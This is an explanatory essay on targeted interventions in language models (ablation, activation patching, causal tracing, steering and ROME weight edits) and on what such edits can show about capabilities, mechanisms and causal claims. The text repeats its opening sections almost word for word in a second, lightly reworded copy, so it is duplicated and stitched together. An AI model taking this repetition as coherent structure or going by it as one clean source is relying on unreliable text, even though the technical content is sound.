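# What Targeted Edits to a Model's Internals Can Show About Its General Capabilities

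## What is a targeted intervention, and what counts as a capability?

A targeted intervention is a deliberate change to a small part of a language model's internal computation, made to see how the model's output changes. The part may be a single attention head, one direction in the model's internal vectors, or one matrix of weights. Such interventions are the main experimental tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by working out its internal computation. Researchers also use them to support broad claims about what a model can do. For example, a researcher might switch off a few components, see the model's score on arithmetic problems fall, and conclude that those components are where the model does mathematics. That is a conclusion about an ability and about how the model works without interference, but the researcher measured only some outputs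 on some prompts.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model predicts "Paris".

The model begins by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96). A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result, so that at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. If we leave out the rescaling steps, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate,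 Steer, and Improve*, do in their survey of intervention methods, one layer performs

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $x^l$ is the residual stream on entering layer $l$, $a^l$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m^l$ is the output of its MLP.

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. One set of a head's weights determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and another determines what it copies from them. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "in", and information about the Eiffel Tower can only get there through attention. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each token position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the activations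 of the MLP's neurons, though "activation" is also used more loosely for any intermediate value the model computes during a run.

Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the vector space, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The site of an intervention, where the researcher makes the change, may therefore be a direction that corresponds to no single component, as well as a head, a neuron or a whole layer.

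After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Exponentiating them and dividing by their total gives probabilities. To see how strongly a model prefers "Paris" to some alternative, researchers often use the logit difference:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$$

A logit difference of 2 means that the model gives "Paris" about 7.4 times the probability of "Rome", since $e^2 \approx 7.4$. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) favor this measure over most others because components add to the residual stream, which makes their effects on the logits roughly additive. The same effect on a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. Raising the logit of "Paris" by 2 takes its probability from 50% to 88%, but from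 99% only to 99.9%. However, the logit difference also rises when "Rome" becomes less likely, so an intervention that merely damages a model that had been confidently answering "Rome" can look like a partial recovery of "Paris". Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

### Four kinds of intervention

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one term and let the remaining layers run as usual. We write $h$ for the activation at the chosen site while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and $\tilde{h}$ for the value that replaces it.

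**Ablation** removes a component's contribution:

$$\tilde{h} = 0 \quad \text{or} \quad \tilde{h} = \bar{h}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the component's average output over a large set of texts. A third version substitutes the component's output on some other input. If ablating a head makes the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" collapse, the head was contributing something that this answer needed. It is hard to say what. The activations on this prompt carry the information that the text is English, that it is a statement about a location, and that the landmark is the Eiffel Tower, and losing any one of these could spoil the answer. Zero is also an arbitrary choice, since nothing about the value zero means "no information" to the layers downstream. Heimersheim and Nanda regard the average as slightly more principled for that reason.

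**Activation patching** narrows the question by copying an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another:

$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{source}}$$

The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and replaces the activation at one site with the saved one. Both are English prompts for a location, so a shift in the output from "Paris" towards "Rome" suggests that the site carries information about which landmark is in the prompt. Other source prompts isolate other properties. Patching from "La tour Eiffel est à" would trace the language of the prompt, and patching from "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" would trace which attribute of the tower is being requested.

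Copying an activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether the site is necessary, meaning that the model fails to answer "Paris" without the original activation. Copying the other way tests whether the site is sufficient, meaning that this one activation brings "Paris" back in a run that would otherwise end in "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If the answer depends on two components together, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but removing one doesn't break it.

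An influential variant, causal tracing, needs only one prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, add random noise to the token vectors of the subject ("The Eiffel Tower"), so that the model tends to lose the answer, and then restore the clean activation at a single site. The site's indirect effect is the probability recovered:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{noised}}(\text{Paris})$$

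Repeating this for every layer and every token gives a map of where restoration helps.

**Steering** adds a fixed vector to the activation:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations over prompts that show some property and subtract the average over prompts that show its opposite or lack it. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, $v$ might be the average over texts about Rome minus the average over texts about Paris, and with a large enough $\alpha$ the model may complete the prompt with "Rome". Patching inserts a value that the model computed on a real input, whereas in steering the researcher chooses $\alpha$ freely and may push the activation far outside the range that ordinary text produces. Steering also adds the same vector whatever the prompt is about, so it might put the Statue of Liberty in Rome as well.

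**A weight edit** changes the model's parameters, and so lasts beyond a single run:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Delta W$$

Fine-tuning, the ordinary way of training a model further, also fits this formula, but a targeted edit keeps $\Delta W$ small and confines it to a chosen place. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced by Meng and colleagues, changes only the second matrix of a single MLP. It treats that matrix as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. The neuron activations $k$ that enter the matrix act as a key, and the output $Wk$ is the value stored under that key. When the model processes the last token of "The Eiffel Tower", the key represents the tower, and the value represents what the model has learned about it.

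To move the tower to Rome, ROME proceeds in three steps. It first finds the key, $k_*$, by averaging the neuron activations at the last token of the tower's name over texts in which the name follows a few random words. The averaging makes the key less dependent on any one context. It then searches for a new value, $v_*$: a vector which, if the MLP produced it at that token, would make the model complete the prompt with "Rome". A penalty in the search discourages changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower moves without ceasing to be a tower. The last step changes the matrix so that the old key returns the new value:

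$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ describes how keys usually vary, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, so the new matrix maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ as intended. The change is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column vector and one row vector, which is about the simplest change one can make to a whole matrix.

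The edit also shifts the output for any other key $k$ by $\Lambda\,(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k)$, so if a subject's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's, its output will move towards Rome too. Of all the changes that make $k_*$ return $v_*$, this one disturbs the stored pairs least, as measured by total squared error, but that error need not be zero.

A successful edit may not reveal where the unedited model had stored the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) challenges the natural assumption that it does. The edit also may not change everything that should follow from the new location.

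### Behaviour, task, capability and mechanism

All four interventions change a behaviour, which is what the model does on a stated set of prompts, as scored by a stated measure. An example is the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" on twenty specific prompts. A task is a kind of problem with a standard of success, such as naming the city where a landmark stands or adding two-digit numbers. A capability is the ability to succeed at a task across varied content, wording and format. A mechanism is the set of components and steps by which the unedited model produces a behaviour.

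Research papers do not always distinguish a task from a capability. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the two terms interchangeably for behaviours that do not rest solely on factual knowledge or memorisation. It calls an attention head task-specific if setting the head's output to zero substantially lowers accuracy on the task but barely affects unrelated tasks. This is a fine working definition and easy to measure. But accuracy depends on the dataset as well as the model, so a task-specific head may serve the ability itself or something else that this dataset happens to require.

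Philosophers have long explained human abilities with a conditional: Anna can swim if she would swim were she to try. The conditional analysis of model abilities applies this idea to machine learning, but replaces "try" so that the definition doesn't depend on whether a language model has intentions. Roughly, a model has the capability to do X if there are some background conditions under which, across many instances of X, its output reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing X. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in it, and the way the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities.

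The test for "directed at" X is a simple behavioural one. The output should change when a researcher changes something that matters to X, and otherwise stay the same. For example, if a model that answers "68" to "What is 41 + 27?" is adding, its answer should become 69 when 41 becomes 42, and should remain 68 when the question is reworded as "Give the sum of 41 and 27". If the prompt had begun with an instruction to reply "68" to every question, the answer would still be correct, but it would not change with the numbers, so it would be no evidence that the model can add.

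This analysis separates having an ability from showing it. A model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another, which suggests that the first prompt was the problem. A model can also succeed without the ability, by recalling an answer from its training data or using a shortcut that happens to work on the test items.

That is the main reason a benchmark score is evidence of a capability rather than the capability itself. A benchmark fixes a list of questions, a format and a scoring rule. We would expect a high score from a capable model, but also from one that had memorised the list. Changes in a score are also hard to interpret. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) points out that most interesting tasks need several abilities at once, and that systems with similar overall scores can differ widely in the abilities behind them. A mathematical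 word problem, for example, requires reading, arithmetic, and writing the answer in the form that the marking program accepts. An intervention that damaged only the model's ability to format the answer could reduce the score to zero while leaving the arithmetic intact.

For similar reasons, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a benchmark score as a noisy aggregate and looks for capability in the model's stable pattern of performance over groups of test items that share structured conditions. One failed item may only reflect ambiguous wording or an error in extracting the answer. Consistent failure on similar items is harder to attribute to such problems.

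The conditional analysis is generous because it requires only some set of background conditions. If a prompt spells out a method step by step, the model might be credited with an ability that we would rather attribute to the prompt's author. The behavioural test also cannot distinguish two abilities that produce the same outputs under all conditions, and for some tasks it is hard to find a change to the input that is clearly irrelevant. In such cases, the best explanation of an output may depend on what happens inside the model, and interventions become part of the evidence for the capability itself.

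The analysis also complicates the interpretation of interventions, because it identifies a model by its architecture and parameters. A weight edit changes the parameters, so the result is strictly a different model, and its successes and failures are not automatically those of the original. Whatever one thinks of this as metaphysics, it seems right to me as a point about evidence, because an experiment on an altered system needs an argument to connect it to the unaltered one.

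## What is a targeted intervention, and what counts as a capability?

A targeted intervention is a deliberate change to a small part of a language model's internal computation, made to see how the model's output changes. The part may be a single attention head, one direction in the model's internal vectors, or one matrix of weights. Such interventions are the main experimental tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computation inside it. Researchers also use them to support broad claims. For example, a researcher might switch off a few components, see the model's score on arithmetic problems fall, and conclude that those components are where the model does mathematics. The researcher has then drawn a conclusion about an ability, and about how the model works without intervention, from some outputs on some prompts.

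### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model predicts "Paris".

The model begins by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96). A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result, so that at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Leaving out the rescaling steps, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*,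 do in their survey of intervention methods, one layer performs

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $x^l$ is the residual stream on entering layer $l$, $a^l$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m^l$ is the output of its MLP.

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. One set of a head's weights determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and another determines what it copies from them. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "in", and without attention no information about the Eiffel Tower could reach that position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each token position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers that the second matrix multiplies are the activations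 of the MLP's neurons. More loosely, an activation is any intermediate value the model computes during a run.

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the vector space. As a result, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The site of an intervention, the place where the researcher makes the change, may therefore be a head, a neuron, a whole layer, or a direction that corresponds to no single component.

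After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Exponentiating them and dividing by their total gives probabilities. To see how strongly a model prefers "Paris" to some alternative, researchers often use the logit difference:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$$

A logit difference of 2 means that the model gives "Paris" about 7.4 times the probability of "Rome", since $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the others they compare, because components add to the residual stream and their effects on the logits are therefore roughly additive too. Effects on probabilities are not additive in this way. The same increase of 2 in the logit of "Paris" raises its probability from 50%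 to 88%, but from 99% to only 99.9%. However, the logit difference can be misleading because it rises when "Rome" becomes less likely as well as when "Paris" becomes more likely. An intervention that merely damages a model that was confidently answering "Rome" can therefore look like a partial recovery of "Paris". Researchers can detect this by checking the two logits separately.

### Four kinds of intervention

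Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one term and let the remaining layers run as usual. We write $h$ for the activation at the chosen site while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and $\tilde{h}$ for its replacement.

Ablation removes a component's contribution:

$$\tilde{h} = 0 \quad \text{or} \quad \tilde{h} = \bar{h}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the component's average output over a large set of texts. Another version substitutes the component's output on some other input. If ablating a head makes the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" collapse, the head was contributing something that this answer needed. It is hard to say what. The activations on this prompt carry the information that the text is English, that it is a statement about a location, and that the landmark is the Eiffel Tower, and losing any one of these could spoil the answer.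 Zero is also an arbitrary choice, since an activation of zero has no special meaning in the model. Heimersheim and Nanda regard the average as slightly more principled for that reason.

Activation patching narrows the question by copying an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another:

$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{source}}$$

The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and replaces the activation at one site with the saved one. Both prompts are in English and both need a location to complete them, so a shift from "Paris" towards "Rome" suggests that the site carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Other source prompts can isolate other properties. Patching from "La tour Eiffel est à" would trace the language of the prompt, and patching from "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" would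 trace which attribute of the tower the model has to supply.

Copying an activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether the site is necessary for the answer "Paris". Copying from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether the site is sufficient, meaning that this one activation brings back "Paris" in a run that would otherwise end in "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If the model needs two components together, removing either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, and removing one does no harm.

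An influential variant, causal tracing, needs only one prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, add random noise to the token vectors of the subject (here, "The Eiffel Tower"), so that the model tends to lose the answer, and then restore the clean activation at a single site. The site's indirect effect is the gain in probability:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{noised}}(\text{Paris})$$

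Repeating this for every layer and every token gives a map of where restoration helps.

Steering adds a fixed vector to the activation:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations over prompts that show some property and subtract the average over prompts that show its opposite. Here $v$ might be the average over texts about Rome minus the average over texts about Paris, and with a large enough $\alpha$ the model may complete the Eiffel Tower prompt with "Rome". Patching inserts a value that the model computed on a real input, but in steering the researcher chooses $\alpha$ freely and may push the activation far outside the range that ordinary text produces. Steering also adds the same vector whatever the prompt is about, so the model might place the Statue of Liberty in Rome as well.

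A weight edit changes the model's parameters, and so lasts beyond a single run:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Delta W$$

Fine-tuning, the ordinary way of training a model further, also fits this formula, but a targeted edit keeps $\Delta W$ small and confines it to a chosen place. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced by Meng and colleagues, changes only the second matrix of a single MLP. It treats this matrix as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. The neuron activations $k$ that enter the matrix act as a key, and the output $Wk$ is the value stored under that key. When the model processes the last token of "The Eiffel Tower", the key represents the tower, and the value represents what the model has learned about it.

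To move the tower to Rome, the editor first needs the key, $k_*$. ROME takes the average of the neuron activations at the last token of the tower's name, over texts in which the name follows a few random words, so that the key does not depend too much on any one context. Next comes a search for a new value, $v_*$: a vector which, if the MLP produced it at that token, would make the model complete the prompt with "Rome". A penalty in the search discourages changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower moves without ceasing to be a tower. It remains to change the matrix so that the old key returns the new value:

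$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ describes how keys usually vary, which Meng and colleagues estimate from a sample of Wikipedia text. When the new matrix is multiplied by $k_*$, the denominator cancels and the result is $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as intended. The change is called "rank-one" because it is the product of a column vector and a row vector, which is about the simplest change one can make to a whole matrix.

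The formula also shows that the edit shifts the output for any other key $k$ by $\Lambda\,(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k)$, so the output for a subject whose key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's will change too. Of all the changes that make $k_*$ return $v_*$, this one causes the smallest total squared error on the existing pairs, but that error need not be zero.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) challenges the natural assumption that a successful edit reveals where the unedited model had stored the fact. A successful edit also leaves open whether the model applies the new fact to everything that should follow from it.

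### Behaviour, task, capability and mechanism

All of these interventions change a behaviour, which is what the model does on a stated set of prompts under a stated measure. An example is the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" on twenty specific prompts. A task is a kind of problem with a standard of success, such as naming the city where a landmark stands or adding two-digit numbers. A capability is an ability to succeed at a task across varied content, wording and format. A mechanism is the components and steps through which the unedited model produces a behaviour.

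The literature does not always distinguish tasks from capabilities. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) use both terms for behaviours that do not depend only on factual knowledge or memorisation. They call an attention head task-specific if removing it substantially lowers performance on the task but barely affects unrelated tasks. This working definition is reasonable and easy to apply. But accuracy depends on the dataset as much as on the model, so the definition leaves open whether the head contributes to the capability or to something else the dataset requires.

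Philosophers have long explained human abilities with a conditional. To say that Anna can swim is to say that she would swim if she tried. The conditional analysis of model abilities applies this idea to machine learning, but replaces "try" so that the definition does not depend on whether a language model has intentions. Roughly, a model has the capability to do X if there are some background conditions under which, reliably over many instances of X, an output succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing X. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in it, and how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities.

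Researchers can test whether a model's behaviour is directed at X by checking that its output changes when they change something that matters to X, and stays the same when they change something that does not. Suppose a model answers "68" to "What is 41 + 27?". If it is adding, the answer should become 69 when 41 becomes 42, and should remain 68 when the question is reworded as "Give the sum of 41 and 27". If the prompt had begun with an instruction to reply "68" to every question, the answer would still be correct, but it would not change with the numbers, so it would not be evidence that the model can add.

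This analysis separates having an ability from showing it. A model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another, in which case it had the ability even when it failed. A model can also succeed without the ability, by recalling an answer from its training data or using a shortcut that happens to work on the test items.

A benchmark score is only evidence of a capability. A benchmark fixes a set of questions and a scoring rule, and a capable model should score highly, but so should one that has memorised the questions. A change in score is also hard to interpret, because most interesting tasks need several abilities at once, as *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) points out, and systems with similar overall scores can differ widely in the abilities behind them. A mathematical word problem requires reading, arithmetic, and writing the answer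 in a form that the marking program accepts. An intervention that damaged only the model's ability to format answers could reduce the score to zero while leaving its arithmetic intact.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a benchmark score as a noisy aggregate and identifies capability with the model's stable pattern of performance across groups of test items that share structured conditions. A model may fail one item only because the wording is ambiguous or its answer was read incorrectly, but such faults are less likely to explain consistent failure on similar items.

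Because the conditional analysis requires only some set of background conditions, it might credit a model with an ability that really belongs to whoever wrote the prompt, for example when the prompt spells out a method step by step. The behavioural test also cannot distinguish two abilities that produce the same outputs under all conditions, and for some tasks it is hard to find a change to the input that is clearly irrelevant. In such cases, the best explanation of an output may depend on what happens inside the model, and interventions become part of the evidence for the capability itself.

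The analysis identifies a model by its architecture and parameters. A weight edit changes the parameters, so the result is, strictly, a different model, and its successes and failures are not automatically those of the original. An experiment on an altered model therefore needs some argument to connect its results to the unaltered one.

### Five claims

An intervention can support claims of very different strength. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

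1. This edit changed this output on these prompts.
2. The site can control the behaviour.
3. The unedited model uses the site to produce the behaviour.
4. The site serves the whole capability, across content, wording and format.
5. The same holds in other models.

Each needs evidence that the one before it does not supply. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, makes a similar point about refusal, a model's declining to answer a harmful request. If changing an activation changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. The experiment does not show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt designed to get round the model's safeguards.

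Comparing two runs is enough to show that an edit changed an output. Showing that the edited site controls the output requires that different changes there produce different, predictable outputs across many prompts. For example, patching from a prompt about the Colosseum should give "Rome", and patching from a prompt about Big Ben should give "London". The experiment also needs a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to randomly chosen components of the same number, type and layer. Without one, nobody can tell whether the site is special or whether any similar disturbance would have had the same effect.

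Even an edit that controls a model's output perfectly doesn't show how the model works without the edit. Moving a clock's hands changes the time it shows without affecting the mechanism that keeps time. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) distinguishes between changing a language model's answer and changing the state from which it goes on to compute. For an edit to change that state, later steps must use the edited value according to its meaning. Suppose a model keeps a running total and an edit changes the total from 8 to 9. If the next number is 4, the model should now reach 13; if it is 6, the model should reach 15. An edit that only pushed the output towards "13" would give 13 both times. Passing this test makes it much more plausible that the edited site holds the total. To show that the unedited model relies on that site,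 a researcher also has to show that the model stores the total there on ordinary inputs and that the sums go wrong when it is removed.

Showing that a site serves a capability requires testing it on varied prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patching result applies only to the prompts used to obtain it. A site that serves the recall of locations should matter for rivers and paintings as well as towers, and for questions and multiple-choice tests as well as unfinished sentences. On the project page for ROME, Meng and colleagues apply a similar standard to single facts. They distinguish knowing a fact from merely saying it, and ask that an edit carry over to other wordings and contexts (generalisation) while leaving other facts unchanged (specificity). Specificity matters for capabilities too, since a site whose removal damages everything the model does can hardly count as the location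 of one skill.

A result from one model has to be tested separately in others, because two models can have the same capability but different mechanisms for it. Matching components by position doesn't work, since head 7 in layer 12 of one model has no particular relation to head 7 in layer 12 of a separately trained model. Getting the same result in many models also doesn't make up for testing too narrow a range of prompts in each. A mechanism for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" could appear in every model examined and still play no part in answering the same question in French.

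## Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is produced?

Researchers often use an edit to check a localisation claim, which is the claim that a model produces a behaviour at a particular site. They pick a promising site by another method, change it, and consider the claim confirmed if the output changes as expected. Hase and colleagues cite 14 studies that reason this way. The edit shows that the site can control the behaviour. The researchers then conclude that the unedited model uses the site to produce it, but that conclusion can be wrong even in a model with only two components.

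### Sufficient, necessary and unique

Suppose a model has components A and B, and answers "yes" when A + B is at least 1 and "no" otherwise. On prompts where the right answer is "yes", both components output 1. On all other prompts, both output 0. Editing the components gives these results:

| Prompt | Edit | A + B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | none | 0 | no |
| "no" | set A to 1 | 1 | yes |
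| "no" | set B to 1 | 1 | yes |
| "yes" | none | 2 | yes |
| "yes" | set A to 0 | 1 | yes |
| "yes" | set B to 0 | 1 | yes |
| "yes" | set both to 0 | 0 | no |

Setting A to 1 turns "no" into "yes", so A is sufficient for the answer. Setting A to 0 on a "yes" prompt changes nothing, so A is not necessary. B behaves the same way, so A is not unique either. A researcher who only set A to 1 on "no" prompts would see the edit succeed every time and might conclude that the model produces "yes" at A.

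If the model instead needed A + B to be at least 2, each component would be necessary but not sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda call the original rule an OR gate and this one an AND gate. A researcher who only removes components one at a time misses both parts of an OR gate, and one who only restores them one at a time misses both parts of an AND gate, no matter how many prompts they test.

The OR gate is an example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows their standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at the same bottle at the same time. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have shattered the bottle. So if an effect would not have happened without its cause, neither rock caused the bottle to shatter. Ablating components one at a time applies this definition of a cause to a neural network,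 so it has the same problem.

It is not clear how often this happens in language models. Mueller expects redundancy to be common, partly because engineers can remove many of a model's weights without much loss in performance. But he also notes that nobody had yet shown, in a large language model, a group of components that were redundant in the way the two rocks are. More often the contributions add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. In the toy model, setting A to 0 on a "yes" prompt does not change the answer, but it lowers the sum from 2 to 1. A researcher who recorded the sum would notice, which is another reason to prefer logit differences to accuracy. A's contribution would stay hidden only if a sum of 2 had no more effect downstream than a sum of 1. Real models do contain backup components, which take over when another component fails, and these raise further problems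 for ablation.

Researchers could in principle find redundant components by removing them in combination, but there are often too many combinations to test. A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads, and far more sets of three or four. Mueller recommends both removing a component where it is active and inserting a high activation where it is normally inactive. He also recommends varied data, because two different components can have the same effect on a narrow set of questions. For example, a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms might both make the model more likely to name a country, and a researcher would need different questions to tell them apart.

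### Three kinds of causal question

Joshi and colleagues place these problems in a general framework. They start from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions and illustrate it with the example of refusal.

An associational question is about correlation, such as whether the activations at some layer differ between the prompts that a model refuses and the prompts that it answers. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, can settle this. But even a very accurate probe does not show that the layer causes refusal, because something earlier in the model might cause both the activations and the refusal. An interventional question is about the effect of changing the activations, such as whether the model then refuses more often, on average, over a set of prompts. A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as whether a model that complied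 with a particular harmful request would have refused it if the activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence for an answer at one level does not justify a claim at the next.

They also ask researchers to state their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it. A typical patching experiment on a site $S$ establishes that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,p(y \mid \text{do}(h_S := \tilde{h}_S),\, x)\,\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,p(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

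Here $\text{do}$ marks a value that the researcher has imposed, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over prompts. So the experiment shows that imposing $\tilde{h}_S$ changes the distribution of outputs on average. The claim that $S$ was necessary on one prompt $x_0$ has a different estimand:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

The left side is the output the model would have given on $x_0$ with the site set to zero. Joshi and colleagues argue that papers often measure the first quantity and then describe the site in words that imply the second. They also looked for this pattern in a survey of how papers word their claims.

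The last part of the framework is the equivalence class, the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Suppose we have made only one edit to the toy model, setting A to 1 on a "no" prompt, and the answer became "yes". This result fits the true rule, but it also fits a rule that depends on A alone and a rule that depends on A and some third component. Next we set A to 0 on a "yes" prompt, and the answer stays "yes", which eliminates the rule that depends on A alone. In every remaining explanation, something besides A can produce "yes", so we can conclude that much. The explanations differ on what it is, so we cannot conclude that it is B. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable when the evidence is enough to determine its value, even if several explanations still fit the evidence.

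The class can be large even under ideal conditions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. In these networks, several circuits (subsets of the network) reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted in more than one way. Several algorithms also matched the same network, sometimes in several places each. It is hard to know how far these results apply to language models. A large model has to meet many more demands at once, which might rule out some explanations, but it also has far more components in which to find them.

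### Can a researcher check necessity on a single prompt?

Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the counterfactual question is what it would have answered if its activation at layer 5 had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the unobserved factors behind the observed case (abduction), make the hypothetical change (action), and work out the result while holding the inferred factors fixed (prediction). According to Joshi and colleagues, activation patching performs only the action step and lacks the structural model that the other two require.

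This seems too pessimistic. Abduction matters in medicine because a doctor cannot go back and treat the same patient differently. If a patient took a drug and recovered, we can only estimate whether she would have recovered without it, and the estimate depends on facts about her that nobody recorded. A run of a language model has no such unrecorded facts, because the weights and the prompt determine the logits, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. The researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights with one activation changed and observe the counterfactual output directly. Mueller, who later co-wrote the paper by Joshi and colleagues, observed that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers have complete control over the computation.

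Randomness enters only when the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate this step from the rest by writing the token at position $t$ as

$$w_t = \underset{w}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \big[\,\text{logit}_t(w) + U_t(w)\,\big]$$

The $U_t(w)$ are independent random numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, drawn from a Gumbel distribution so that each token is sampled with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Once the $U_t(w)$ are fixed, so is the text. If the question concerns logits, there is nothing for abduction to infer. If it concerns sampled text, the researcher has to reuse the same random numbers, or the edited run might differ from the original by chance. If the numbers weren't saved, Ravfogel and colleagues draw new ones that are consistent with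 the observed text. The worry about structural models does apply here, since two ways of sampling can give identical probabilities and still disagree about what the text would have been. Researchers who run their own experiments can avoid the problem by saving the random numbers or by always taking the most likely token.

Running the model once more settles whether an output would have changed if a given activation had been zero. Interpreting the result is harder, partly because it can depend on the replacement value. Suppose the toy model needed A + B to be at least 1.5 to answer "yes". Setting A to 0 on a "yes" prompt gives a sum of 1, and the answer becomes "no". But if half of all prompts are "yes" prompts, A's average is 0.5, and setting A to its average gives a sum of 1.5, so the answer stays "yes". Both results are correct, so whether A counts as necessary depends on whether removing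 it means setting it to zero or to its average.

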